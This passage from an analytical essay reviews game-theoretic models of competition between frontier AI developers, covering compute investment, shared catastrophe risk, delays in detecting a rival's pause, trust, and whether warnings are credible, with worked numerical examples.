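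Chips therefore commit a developer less than their price suggests, since it can rent them out, resell them or use them to serve customers. Transformer cited an estimate in 2025 that OpenAI used 44% of its computing to run models, rather than for training or experiments. Even a contract the developer can't cancel, like Anthropic's, is weak evidence that it would finish a particular training run while customers are waiting for the chips. If demand collapsed, idle chips would be worth little to anyone else, and the developer would give up little by using them for training. Rivals would then have more reason to believe that it would carry on, although the prize would probably have shrunk too.

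Money spent on a data centre is harder to recover. The owner cannot move the building or its power supply, but can still use the data centre for other computing or rent it out. A data centre is also hard to hide, and companies often announce their plans. Transformer reported that Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion.

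A large site can also make a training run cheaper to finish. According to Transformer, observers thought in 2025 that xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, was the only single data centre big enough for a pretraining run of 10^27 operations. Other companies would have had to connect several centres, which is less efficient. In terms of the three-step race, xAI had already completed a step that its rivals could see.

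A developer can't recover the chip time it used to make a *base model*, the product of pretraining, and selling the model would help a competitor. So a developer with a good base model has a strong reason to go on to the next stage. But rivals may not know that it has one. Transformer reported that some people suggested xAI had completed a 10^27 run, while other estimates put the run at about a tenth of that size. A developer can't deter its rivals with a run that they can't detect or measure, although the run still affects what the developer does next.

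Smaller experimental runs are the most private of these investments. The developer can't resell the chip time and keeps only what it learns, which may be that the large run isn't worth doing. In the three-step race, each payment brings a developer closer to a known prize, but experiments may show that the prize is smaller than the developer hoped.

A completed base model can lose its value. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. By then, RL was a cheaper way to get similar gains. If he is right, OpenAI had paid for more of the steps on the old route and was still behind on a task that mattered to it. This is one analyst's view of what OpenAI thought, but it suggests that leapfrogging is a real possibility in AI, and that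 a follower hoping to find a cheaper method has reason to stay in the race.

Of these investments, data centres come closest to meeting Ruble's conditions, while base models and experiments are harder to recover but also harder to see. Visibility matters for most of the results above. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the 1983, 1985 and 1987 papers as models in which companies observe their rivals' progress and respond to it. AI developers can observe each other's buildings and released models fairly well, but they have a poor view of the work in between. They are probably more like the companies in the model with information lags than like A and B in the three-step race. If so, even a developer that is somewhat behind has reason to continue.

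### Predictions about spending

These models predict that developers make the most effort when they are level with each other. As with launch dates, a growing market could explain a general rise in spending. It would be stronger evidence if two developers at a similar stage spent more on the next model when a rival caught up, and less when the rival fell back. Total computing budgets are a poor measure of effort because they include the computing used to serve customers. Spending on training and research would be a better measure, though companies rarely publish it for individual models.

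The prediction that laggards drop out depends on second place bringing little reward. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that two companies could not both make money by staying in the race to the end. But AI developers can sell a model that isn't the best, and a government may pay to keep a national developer going. A laggard might therefore stop training frontier models but stay in the industry by selling cheaper ones. It might also skip one generation of models and return for the next, particularly if it kept its data centres. It would be evidence against the race models if several laggards with no realistic way of catching up kept paying for frontier training runs, even though the rewards of second place did not cover the cost.

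A clear leader should slow to the pace it would choose alone. That pace could still be fast, so the prediction is only that the leader slows as its lead grows. It might also slow for other reasons, such as a chip shortage or a failed training run. One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether the leader speeds up again when a rival closes the gap.

Another testable prediction is that if developers learn about each other's progress only after long delays, a follower should stay in the race from further behind, and a leader should need a larger lead before it slows down. A leader that wants to discourage its rivals would then have a reason to publicise its progress, but doing so might also help them by showing which methods work.

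## Does a catastrophe that would hit everyone slow the race?

In the race models so far, a developer that moves too early bears the harm from its own mistakes. But if an AI model escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic, the result would be a *shared catastrophe*, which harms every developer no matter which one caused it.

A developer that holds back is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival. The threat of a shared catastrophe may therefore not slow the race, though it seems natural to expect that it would, and that a worse one would slow it more. Tan concludes that even an enormous shared catastrophe would not delay any developer. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that rivals who can see each other stop would both halt at or before a predictable point. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival.

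### A race with no dates

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of this problem, which Armstrong and colleagues later published in the journal *AI & Society*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

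c − s.

The team with the highest score wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it wins 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss are equal when

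s = μ/(e × n),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. A third team raises that to two thirds. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to zero.

Knowing how capable the teams are can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability. It rises to 42% if each also knows its rival's, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own.

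A worse disaster makes these teams more careful. Enmity is how much worse losing is than winning, divided by how much worse a disaster is than winning, so it falls when the disaster gets worse and the prize stays the same. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing 0 and a disaster −10. Enmity is then 0.5. If the disaster is worth −30 instead, enmity is 0.25. With two uninformed teams and μ = 0.25, this drop in enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%.

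The model does not include time. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot wait to learn more or respond to a rival, and "first" only means having the highest score. The model therefore describes how much care rivals take, but it cannot predict when they act unless time is added.

### Waiting to learn about the danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models a race in which two states compete to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state either waits or deploys. It can choose a bolder version, which is more likely to win, or a more cautious one, which is less likely to cause a disaster. Knowledge grows by chance over time, and a state that knows more can deploy the same version more safely. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk.

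To see when both states would wait, suppose neither is ahead. If a state tries the cautious version now, it has a 50% chance of ending the race in that period, either by winning or by causing a disaster. Suppose also that losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and that the bold version is too dangerous for either state to choose.

On a scale where a disaster is a loss of 1, if both developers wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing the race and an expected loss of 0.15. If one tries the cautious version now, it risks a disaster, and half the time nothing happens and it again faces an expected loss of 0.15. Its expected loss from trying is therefore 0.075 plus the chance of disaster. Both can wait as long as that chance is at least 7.5%, because trying is then no better than waiting.

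If the disaster becomes three times as bad but losing the race is no worse than before, losing is only 10% as bad as a disaster, and the states can wait even when the chance of disaster is as low as 2.5%. So here too, a worse shared catastrophe encourages restraint, because a state that waits can expect its rival to wait too.

Making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, one state starts ahead and losing is again 30% as bad as a disaster. If the boldest version a state can deploy has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, the safest equilibrium is for both states to wait. They deploy only if the laggard catches up, and then they choose a cautious version. Working through their numbers gives about a 4% chance that the race ends in disaster. If safety research cuts the danger of the boldest version from 25% to 16%, both states deploy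 it immediately, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. A large enough improvement in safety would bring it back down.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a state that has fallen behind can be dangerous. In the models of investment in steps, a laggard often drops out because catching up costs money. In their model, it can deploy the technology it already has, and the only downside is the risk. If it badly wants to avoid losing and its technology has a decent chance of working, it may deploy despite that risk, and it would become more cautious if it caught up. If enmity is lower, or its technology is too weak to win, it waits, and the race is then more dangerous when the two states are level.

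### Why the size of the loss can cancel

Tan's developers face a single decision, whether to launch *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which he means AI that can do all human cognitive work. A safe launch is worth V. The follower gets a share S of that, and the leader gets the rest and pays the launch cost I. With probability π the launch is safe. Otherwise each developer loses D, whichever of them launched. This gives

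value of leading = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

value of following = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them.

Suppose a safe launch is worth 100, the winner takes everything, launching costs 10, and the chance of a safe launch is 50%. If each developer loses 100 in a catastrophe, the leader expects −10 and the follower −50. Both expect to lose, but leading is better by 40. If each loses 1,000 instead, the leader expects −460 and the follower −500, so leading is still better by 40.

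With these numbers, leading beats following whenever a safe launch is worth more than 20. A developer without a rival would launch only if a safe launch were worth at least 120, or 1,020 with the larger catastrophe. Tan calls the range between 20 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. He concludes that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that showed everyone the danger, would not stop the race unless it led governments to change what the developers stand to gain or lose.

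In Tan's model, only the size of the loss cancels out of the comparison between leading and following. The chance of a catastrophe still matters, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize. If the chance of a safe launch falls from 50% to 10%, leading doesn't beat following until a safe launch is worth 100. News that a catastrophe is more likely can therefore delay a launch, even though news that it would be worse cannot.

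Tan adds that developers may disagree about who is safer. Suppose one puts its own chance of a safe launch at 55% and its rival's at 50%. Launching first lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by 5 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and by 50 if it means a loss of 1,000. The worse the catastrophe, the sooner such a developer wants to launch. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, though their companies cannot all be the safest. A developer that thought its rival was safer would hold back for the same reason.

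A government could restore restraint by charging only the leader for an unsafe launch, since that charge would not cancel out. Tan calculates that the charge would have to be twice each developer's loss from the catastrophe, and concedes that nobody could put up that much as security against a global catastrophe. The government could also increase the prize for coming second. In the example with a loss of 100, the follower would have to receive about 45% of the prize for the rivals to wait as long as would be best for them jointly.

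### How far rivals go when each can see the other stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either company is still developing, a disaster could end all profits for both, and this risk rises with the level of the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

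In their score contest, a company's profit is a prize that grows with its own technology, multiplied by its share of the market. Let x be its technology and y its rival's. Its profit is proportional to

e^(0.3x) × e^x/(e^x + e^y).

The 0.3 is a company's gain from its own progress. The rivalry parameter, which controls how strongly a lead affects market share, is 1. Each company's technology equals the time it has spent developing, and the hazard at time t is 0.2e^(0.4t).

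A little more progress raises all future profits by a certain proportion, and the hazard is the rate at which the company risks losing them all. It should therefore continue if the proportional gain exceeds the hazard. Here the proportional gain is

0.3 + 1 × (1 − its market share).

When the companies are level, each has half the market, so the gain is 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 when e^(0.4t) = 4, which gives

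t = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.47.

This is the ceiling, beyond which a company would not continue even if its rival stopped. If one company stops there, the other sees it and stops too. Both companies can work this out, so neither goes further.

The companies cannot agree to stop together much earlier. At t = 2, the hazard is only about 0.45, so if one company stopped, the other would gain by carrying on and taking some of its customers. Fudenberg and Koh show that the companies either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times below it. With rivalry at 1, one equilibrium has both stop at the ceiling. When rivalry is stronger than about 1.8, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the first company stops earlier and lets the other pull ahead.

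The floor is the date at which a company would stop if its rival had never started. Such a company already has most of the market, so it has less to gain from progress and stops at about 1.91. A single authority acting in the two companies' joint interest would stop both even earlier, at about 1.01. When both advance at the same pace, neither gains market share, so their joint profit rises at a rate of only 0.3.

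| Where development stops | Initial hazard 0.2 | Chance of disaster by then | Initial hazard 0.4 | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both companies together | 1.01 | 22% | 0 | 0% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% | 0.94 | 37% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% | 1.73 | 63% |

Doubling the initial hazard halves the ceiling, so danger does slow these companies. But a race that eventually stops can still be very dangerous. At the original ceiling, the companies have run a 78% risk of disaster, compared with 22% at the date that would be best for them jointly. The hazards are illustrative, and lower ones would give different risks.

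The size of the loss matters too. In the example, a disaster costs a company only its future profits. If the company also lost a sum equal to those profits, the hazard would count double in its decision, and the ceiling would again be 1.73.

### Which assumptions produce the disagreement?

Tan's follower is a developer whose rival launches immediately. If a developer is sure its rival will do that, its own restraint achieves nothing, so the catastrophe should drop out of the comparison. But Tan never compares leading with both developers waiting.

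Suppose that another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 75%, and that each developer would then have an even chance of being first. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, each developer's expected payoff is 7.5 from waiting together and −10 from launching now. If the loss is 1,000, the expected payoffs are about −218 and −460. The larger loss therefore raises the advantage of waiting together over launching now from 17.5 to about 243.

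Tan's comparison of AGI with nuclear deterrence depends on the same assumption. He finds that a more destructive war does deter a first strike, because a country that doesn't strike survives, but this assumes that the other country also holds back. He justifies treating AGI differently on the ground that the loser could not retaliate. He also discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first-mover advantage. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas his developers are already racing. That may describe the United States and China, but it assumes that neither can still persuade the other to wait.

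Even if both developers would rather wait, the undercutting in the launch-date example could restore Tan's conclusion. Suppose both plan to launch in a year. If one launches a day before the other, it takes the whole prize and adds only one day's worth of danger. Under Tan's formula for how safety improves with time, a developer gains from a head start of up to nearly nine months if the loss from a catastrophe is 100, about two months if it is 1,000, and about a week if it is 10,000. A worse catastrophe makes long head starts unattractive, but a developer will still launch a day early if that wins it the whole prize.

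In Fudenberg and Koh's contest, a company that leads by a day gains a day's worth of extra market share, so a small lead doesn't win a large prize. Raising the rivalry parameter from 1 to 4 makes small leads more valuable and moves the ceiling from 3.47 to 6.11, although one company may then stop well below it. The most important difference between this model and Tan's is probably how much a small lead is worth. Fudenberg and Koh's contest looks more realistic for ordinary releases, because customers can switch when a better model appears. Tan's assumption fits better if the first state to build AGI could dominate all the others.

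Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on strong assumptions. A company that stops must know that its rival will see it stop and then stop as well. Otherwise it loses customers while the danger continues, since one developer at the frontier creates as much risk as two. They assume that each company sees the other stop immediately, and show that delays in detection can undo the result. They also assume that stopping ends the danger. If models already in use stayed dangerous, stopping would remove only part of the risk, though a company would have an extra reason not to build a more dangerous model.

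Public statements by AI executives sound more like a coordination problem than like Tan's race. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Executives can make such statements without committing to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do.

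### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger from one company largely replaces the danger from the other. In practice, each developer's experiments might add to the total danger. Gan (2026) assumes they do in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and asks why competing developers go faster than they would under a common rule.

Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all three have at stake. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies the developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

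Delay lowers the risk because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the *cumulative hazard*, the hazard added up over the whole race, before a developer accepts it. A common rule that maximized the developers' joint payoff would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which is what a month's delay costs in discounted money. A racing developer demands about 8.25 points, made up as follows:

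- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points.
- The *hazard externality* accounts for 0.5 points. Each developer's research produces a third of the total hazard, and it ignores the harm to the other two, so it needs three times the reduction before a month is worth it.
- The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 points, because a month's delay would also worsen the developer's odds of winning.

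Gan then removes the contest and the externality separately to see how far each affects the outcome.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule (63 of 69 percentage points). Removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the externality strengthen each other. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard gives everything it gains from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that hazard. Qi's estimate that fear of the rival explains about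 nine tenths of early release also comes from removing the rival first, so it may depend on the order too.

The contest explains less of the gap if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe for the racing developers, the contest explains 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. On average it explains 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

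None of these figures measures what real developers do. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. Gan therefore attributes to the prize whatever discounting and the externality cannot explain. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the race took less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would make developers choose the 50% share.

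Gan also leaves out the revenue developers earn from customers during the race, which real companies care about a great deal. Gan assumes that each developer fixes its research share at the start and cannot respond when a rival pulls ahead. The common rule would hold capability research to 0.06% of computing for almost six years, which no company or government seems likely to accept. If the rule could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

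The model is more useful for comparing policies. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk to 54%, but the developers respond by raising their research share to 75%. This resembles Stafford and colleagues' finding that safer technology leads to bolder use, although here the extra safety still helps overall. Publishing all research findings immediately would remove both the contest and the externality, because nobody could get ahead and everyone's research would advance the same technology. Gan points out that real publications come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals could read them.

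A developer that slows down alone reduces the danger in this model, because it stops adding its own share of the risk. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% research share alone, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

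## What must developers know about each other before they can wait?

The rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model halt at or before a ceiling because each sees immediately when the other stops and is sure that the other would stop in return. AI developers can't count on either condition. A company's data centres look much the same after it halts a training run, and its rivals may not believe an announcement.

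### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose developer A stops and B learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, A's technology stays where it is while B takes some of A's customers, and the danger continues because B is still advancing. Once B learns that A has stopped, it stops too, provided both are already past the ceiling. The danger then ends, but A never recovers what it lost.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a developer's profit rises at a rate of 50% a year from its own progress and falls at a rate of 25% a year from its rival's. They do not name a unit of time, so the years are only illustrative. Racing leads to disaster after one year on average, and the discount rate is 10% a year. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, the outcomes are worth the following to a developer, in years of its current profit.

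| What happens | Value to the developer |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival has stopped, and the developer races until it hears | 5.5 |
| The developer stops, and the rival races until it hears | 3.2 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 |
| The developer stops, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Stopping first is better than racing forever, but stopping second is better still. Each developer would therefore like the other to go first.

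Stopping first is less attractive when news takes longer to arrive. If the average delay is more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, so racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Stopping today is also still an equilibrium if each developer expects the other to stop today.

If the average delay is shorter than 15 years, both developers stop in finite time in every equilibrium. They may still hold out at first, each hoping the other will give in, which game theorists call a *war of attrition*. But a developer gains from holding out only until its rival hears the news, and every extra day of racing harms both. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the delay is short, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

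So a delay of a few months would not keep these two developers racing forever, as long as each was sure the other would respond. The threshold is long because a safe future is worth ten years of profit to them, while racing is worth little more than one year. Less patient developers need to find out sooner, and with a discount rate of 50% the threshold falls to three years.

### When the rival may never stop

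Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each developer might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They call this type "crazy", but it could be a company that doesn't believe in the danger or a government that considers losing worse than a disaster. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described China this way: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

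A developer that stops beside such a rival gets 0.7 instead of the 1.2 it would get by racing. Whether it takes that risk depends on its trust, meaning the probability it gives to the rival's being willing to stop. With an average delay of two years, the example has three zones:

- If trust is below about 9%, both developers race forever in every equilibrium.
- If trust is between about 9% and 17%, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Developers that expect each other to stop today will do so, but neither would go first without that expectation, so they may also race forever.
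- If trust is above about 17%, a developer gains by stopping first even if its rival would race until it heard the news. Two developers that are both willing to stop could still race forever, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. At 50% trust, the probability is at most 4.4%.

These percentages are low because racing in the example is so deadly that even a small chance of escaping it is worth a gamble. If the hazard rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the developers would race forever unless trust were at least about 38%, and there would be no middle zone.

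Faster news always makes stopping first more attractive, but it can undermine an agreement to stop at the same time. Suppose trust is 8.3% and both developers plan to stop today. Either could secretly keep going until it confirmed that the other had stopped. The table shows what each choice is worth.

| Average delay | Stop together as planned | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race forever |
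|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news of whether a rival has stopped takes three years, waiting for it means a long period of unnecessary danger if the rival has stopped, so each developer does better to keep to the plan. When the news takes one year, waiting adds less danger, and it protects a developer from being the only one to stop. Both would wait for the other, so neither stops. With a delay of six months, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever, but the developers may still fail to stop.

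So a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse, though in this example only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news moves the developers straight from the middle zone to the high one. The finding is a reason to make monitoring fast and to build trust alongside it, but not a good reason to forgo monitoring.

### Knowing how capable the rival is

A developer may also want to know how advanced its rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether that knowledge makes a race safer. Its model adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' contest, in which two states trade care against performance. A parameter m, the *decisiveness* of the race, controls how much performance affects who wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and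 88% if m is 20.

They compare three cases. In the unknown case, neither state knows its own capability or the other's. In the private case, each state knows only its own. In the public case, each state knows both.

The results below come from solving the model for three gaps in capability, assuming that capabilities are public, m is 6 and each state dislikes losing as much as a disaster. A safety level of 1 means full precautions.

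| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 19% |

When two states learn that they are level, both cut their precautions, because a small gain in performance could decide the race. A leader that learns it is far ahead can be more careful. In this example, the laggard becomes more reckless as the gap widens, but it rarely wins, so the overall danger still falls. If losing matters less to the states, a laggard that learns it is far behind may also take more care.

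When capabilities are private, a strong state takes more care because it is probably ahead. A weak state takes little, in the hope that its rival is weak too. Revealing both capabilities therefore lowers the risk in races between unequal states and raises it in races between close ones. Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness (m). In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Even then the difference can be small. If luck played no part, their formulas would give a chance of disaster in that example of about 49% either way.

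A race in which no state knows its own strength is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. A state that doesn't know its own strength thinks it has an even chance of being ahead, so it has less reason to gamble than a state that knows it is weak. But AI developers constantly test their own models, so nobody could recreate that ignorance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when progress depends heavily on luck, and that secrecy is safer near the end. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured m. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, revealing their exact positions could well encourage them to cut corners. The gap with China is larger, so the effect of openness there is less clear.

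The risk is also higher if the loser can cause a disaster, as in AI, where every developer trains and tests its own models. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In the unknown case, if winner and loser contribute equally to the danger and each dislikes losing as much as a disaster, both choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster.

The article's historical evidence is weaker than its theory. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that proof of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged this build-up. But by 1961 American officials knew that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States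 kept building, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000, so ignorance of the rival can't explain most of the build-up.

Their example of a close race is more convincing. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and given its own low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government made its programme a priority again and launched a satellite within four months. This fits the prediction that revealing a close rival speeds up a race, though one would expect the loss of prestige to have the same effect.

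### What secret progress does to the date

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model doesn't include timing, so it can't show whether secrecy makes rivals act sooner. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) addresses that question with a model in which two companies each improve an innovation in secret. Improvements arrive at random, and research costs money. Either company can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, and the one that does gets more than its rival.

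Suppose a company makes an average of one improvement a year, each worth an average of $20 million, and spends $2 million a year on research. The discount rate is 10%, and the loser gets nothing. Another year of research would then add an average of $18 million after costs. A company without a rival would continue until its innovation was worth $180 million, when a year's delay would also cost $18 million.

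A company with a hidden rival starts with nearly the same standard, because the rival has had little time to invent anything. As time passes without a patent, the rival has probably made more progress, so the company lowers its standard towards about $16 million. At that point, the company assumes its rival will patent as soon as it makes another improvement.

If both companies could see each other's progress, they would have that fear from the start. In this example they would stop by the time their two innovations were worth about $33 million in total. Secrecy prevents the rapid undercutting in the launch example because neither company knows whether its rival is close to moving.

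Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, a race ends later on average when progress is private than when it is public, even compared with the public equilibrium in which the companies wait longest. A particular secret race may still end early. Secrecy also doesn't remove preemption. If the loser's payoff doesn't depend on how good the winner's innovation is, the companies always patent at a lower standard than they would choose as a team. In other cases, Hopenhayn and Squintani prove this only for the late stages of a race.

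Other kinds of secrecy also encourage waiting. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models a company that doesn't know whether it has a rival until the rival moves. This uncertainty tends to preserve some of the profit that preemption would otherwise destroy. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) models rivals that each receive private evidence about whether a risky project is any good. If a company's rival hasn't invested, the rival may have seen bad results, so the company waits for more evidence of its own before investing.

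These findings are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's, because hiding progress has a different effect from hiding a decision to stop. Hiding progress can delay a release, since a rival that can't see how close you are has less reason to undercut you on a particular day. But a race usually lasts longer when you hide that you have stopped, because your rival can't respond to a stop it doesn't know about. A later release is also not necessarily less dangerous. The companies in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model keep improving their innovations while they wait, and an AI developer that did the same would be building more capable models in private.

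Publishing all research immediately, as in Gan's model, differs from announcing a test score because it also gives rivals the methods. A rival that sees only the score learns that it is behind but gets no help catching up.

### Warnings that look like a trick

Suppose a developer finds evidence that the next generation of models will be dangerous. It would want its rivals to slow down, but it would want that even if the evidence were weak. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem. In the model, two AI labs each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

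A developer might ignore a rival's warning of danger because the warning could easily be false. Suppose the danger is real in 10% of cases and the rival always warns of it, but also sends a false warning in 30% of the safe cases. The chance that a given warning is true is then 27%. If the developer can check the evidence and catch two thirds of the false warnings, a warning that passes the check has a 53% chance of being true.

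The paper describes a "hysteresis trap," in which labs afraid of losing their place in the race set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. A lab that discloses only its most alarming results can make this worse, because its rival learns to discount whatever it shares. Warnings are most credible when the recipient is close to being able to verify the evidence independently.

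A developer can probably warn a rival more easily if the rival has similar models, because it can try to reproduce the dangerous behaviour. A rival with weaker models would have to take the leader's word. Unfortunately, close rivals also have the strongest reason to race. A public disaster would be easier to believe than a warning, though Tan doubts that even a disaster would slow the race by itself.

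### What can rivals actually see?

Outsiders can see a good deal of what an AI developer does, but most of it reveals little about whether the developer has stopped.

| What a rival can look at | What it can learn | Whether it would reveal a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | How capable they are, some time after training | Only when an expected release doesn't appear |
| Data-centre construction | How much computing the developer may soon have | Rarely, since it may need the site to serve customers |
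| Job advertisements and staff moves | Which kinds of work are growing | Slowly and unreliably |
| Training runs in progress | Little without a leak or an announcement | Not from outside |
| Models in internal use | Little without a leak or an announcement | Not from outside |

Suppose a developer stops training in January, after finishing a model that it releases in March. If it usually releases one every four months, its rivals expect another in July. They may not suspect anything until August, seven months after it stopped. Even then, they can't tell a deliberate stop from a failed run or a model the developer has kept for itself.

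A developer can't reliably tell whether a rival has stopped training by watching its data centres, because they stay busy with customers' requests afterwards. Hiring is an unreliable sign too, because a company may recruit for products or safety work while it has no large training run under way.

Developers can be further ahead than their public models suggest. In September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, its flagship, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Rivals that judged OpenAI by Astra would have underestimated it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) noted that AI research had gone from very open to much more secretive. In its simulated races, players often stole model weights or research secrets without the victims' knowledge, so a developer could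 also misjudge a rival that had stolen its work.

Countries have more ways to spy on each other than companies do, but better security makes spying harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses an arrangement in which countries hold back because their rivals could sabotage a dangerous project. This would depend partly on whether countries could see each other's progress. Relatively weak security would help with that, but would also make the weights easier to steal. The report leaves open what level of security is right and which verification methods would work.

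For companies, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests an embedded evaluator, such as METR, that tracks research from inside. The evaluator could confirm each week that a company had no large training run under way, without revealing how capable the company's best model was. Rivals would then learn within days that a company had stopped or resumed large training runs, and close competitors would not get regular updates on each other's capabilities that might tempt them to cut corners. They would still have to trust that the evaluator could see all of the company's computing, including any it rented elsewhere.

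## Can a threat to resume racing make a rival wait?

An embedded evaluator could tell a developer within days that a rival had sped up, but this helps only if the developer can respond. The simplest response is to speed up too. Fudenberg and Koh's first model did not allow this, because a company that stopped could never restart. In their second model, presented in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two developers can change speed, pause or resume at any time.

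### Racing and pacing

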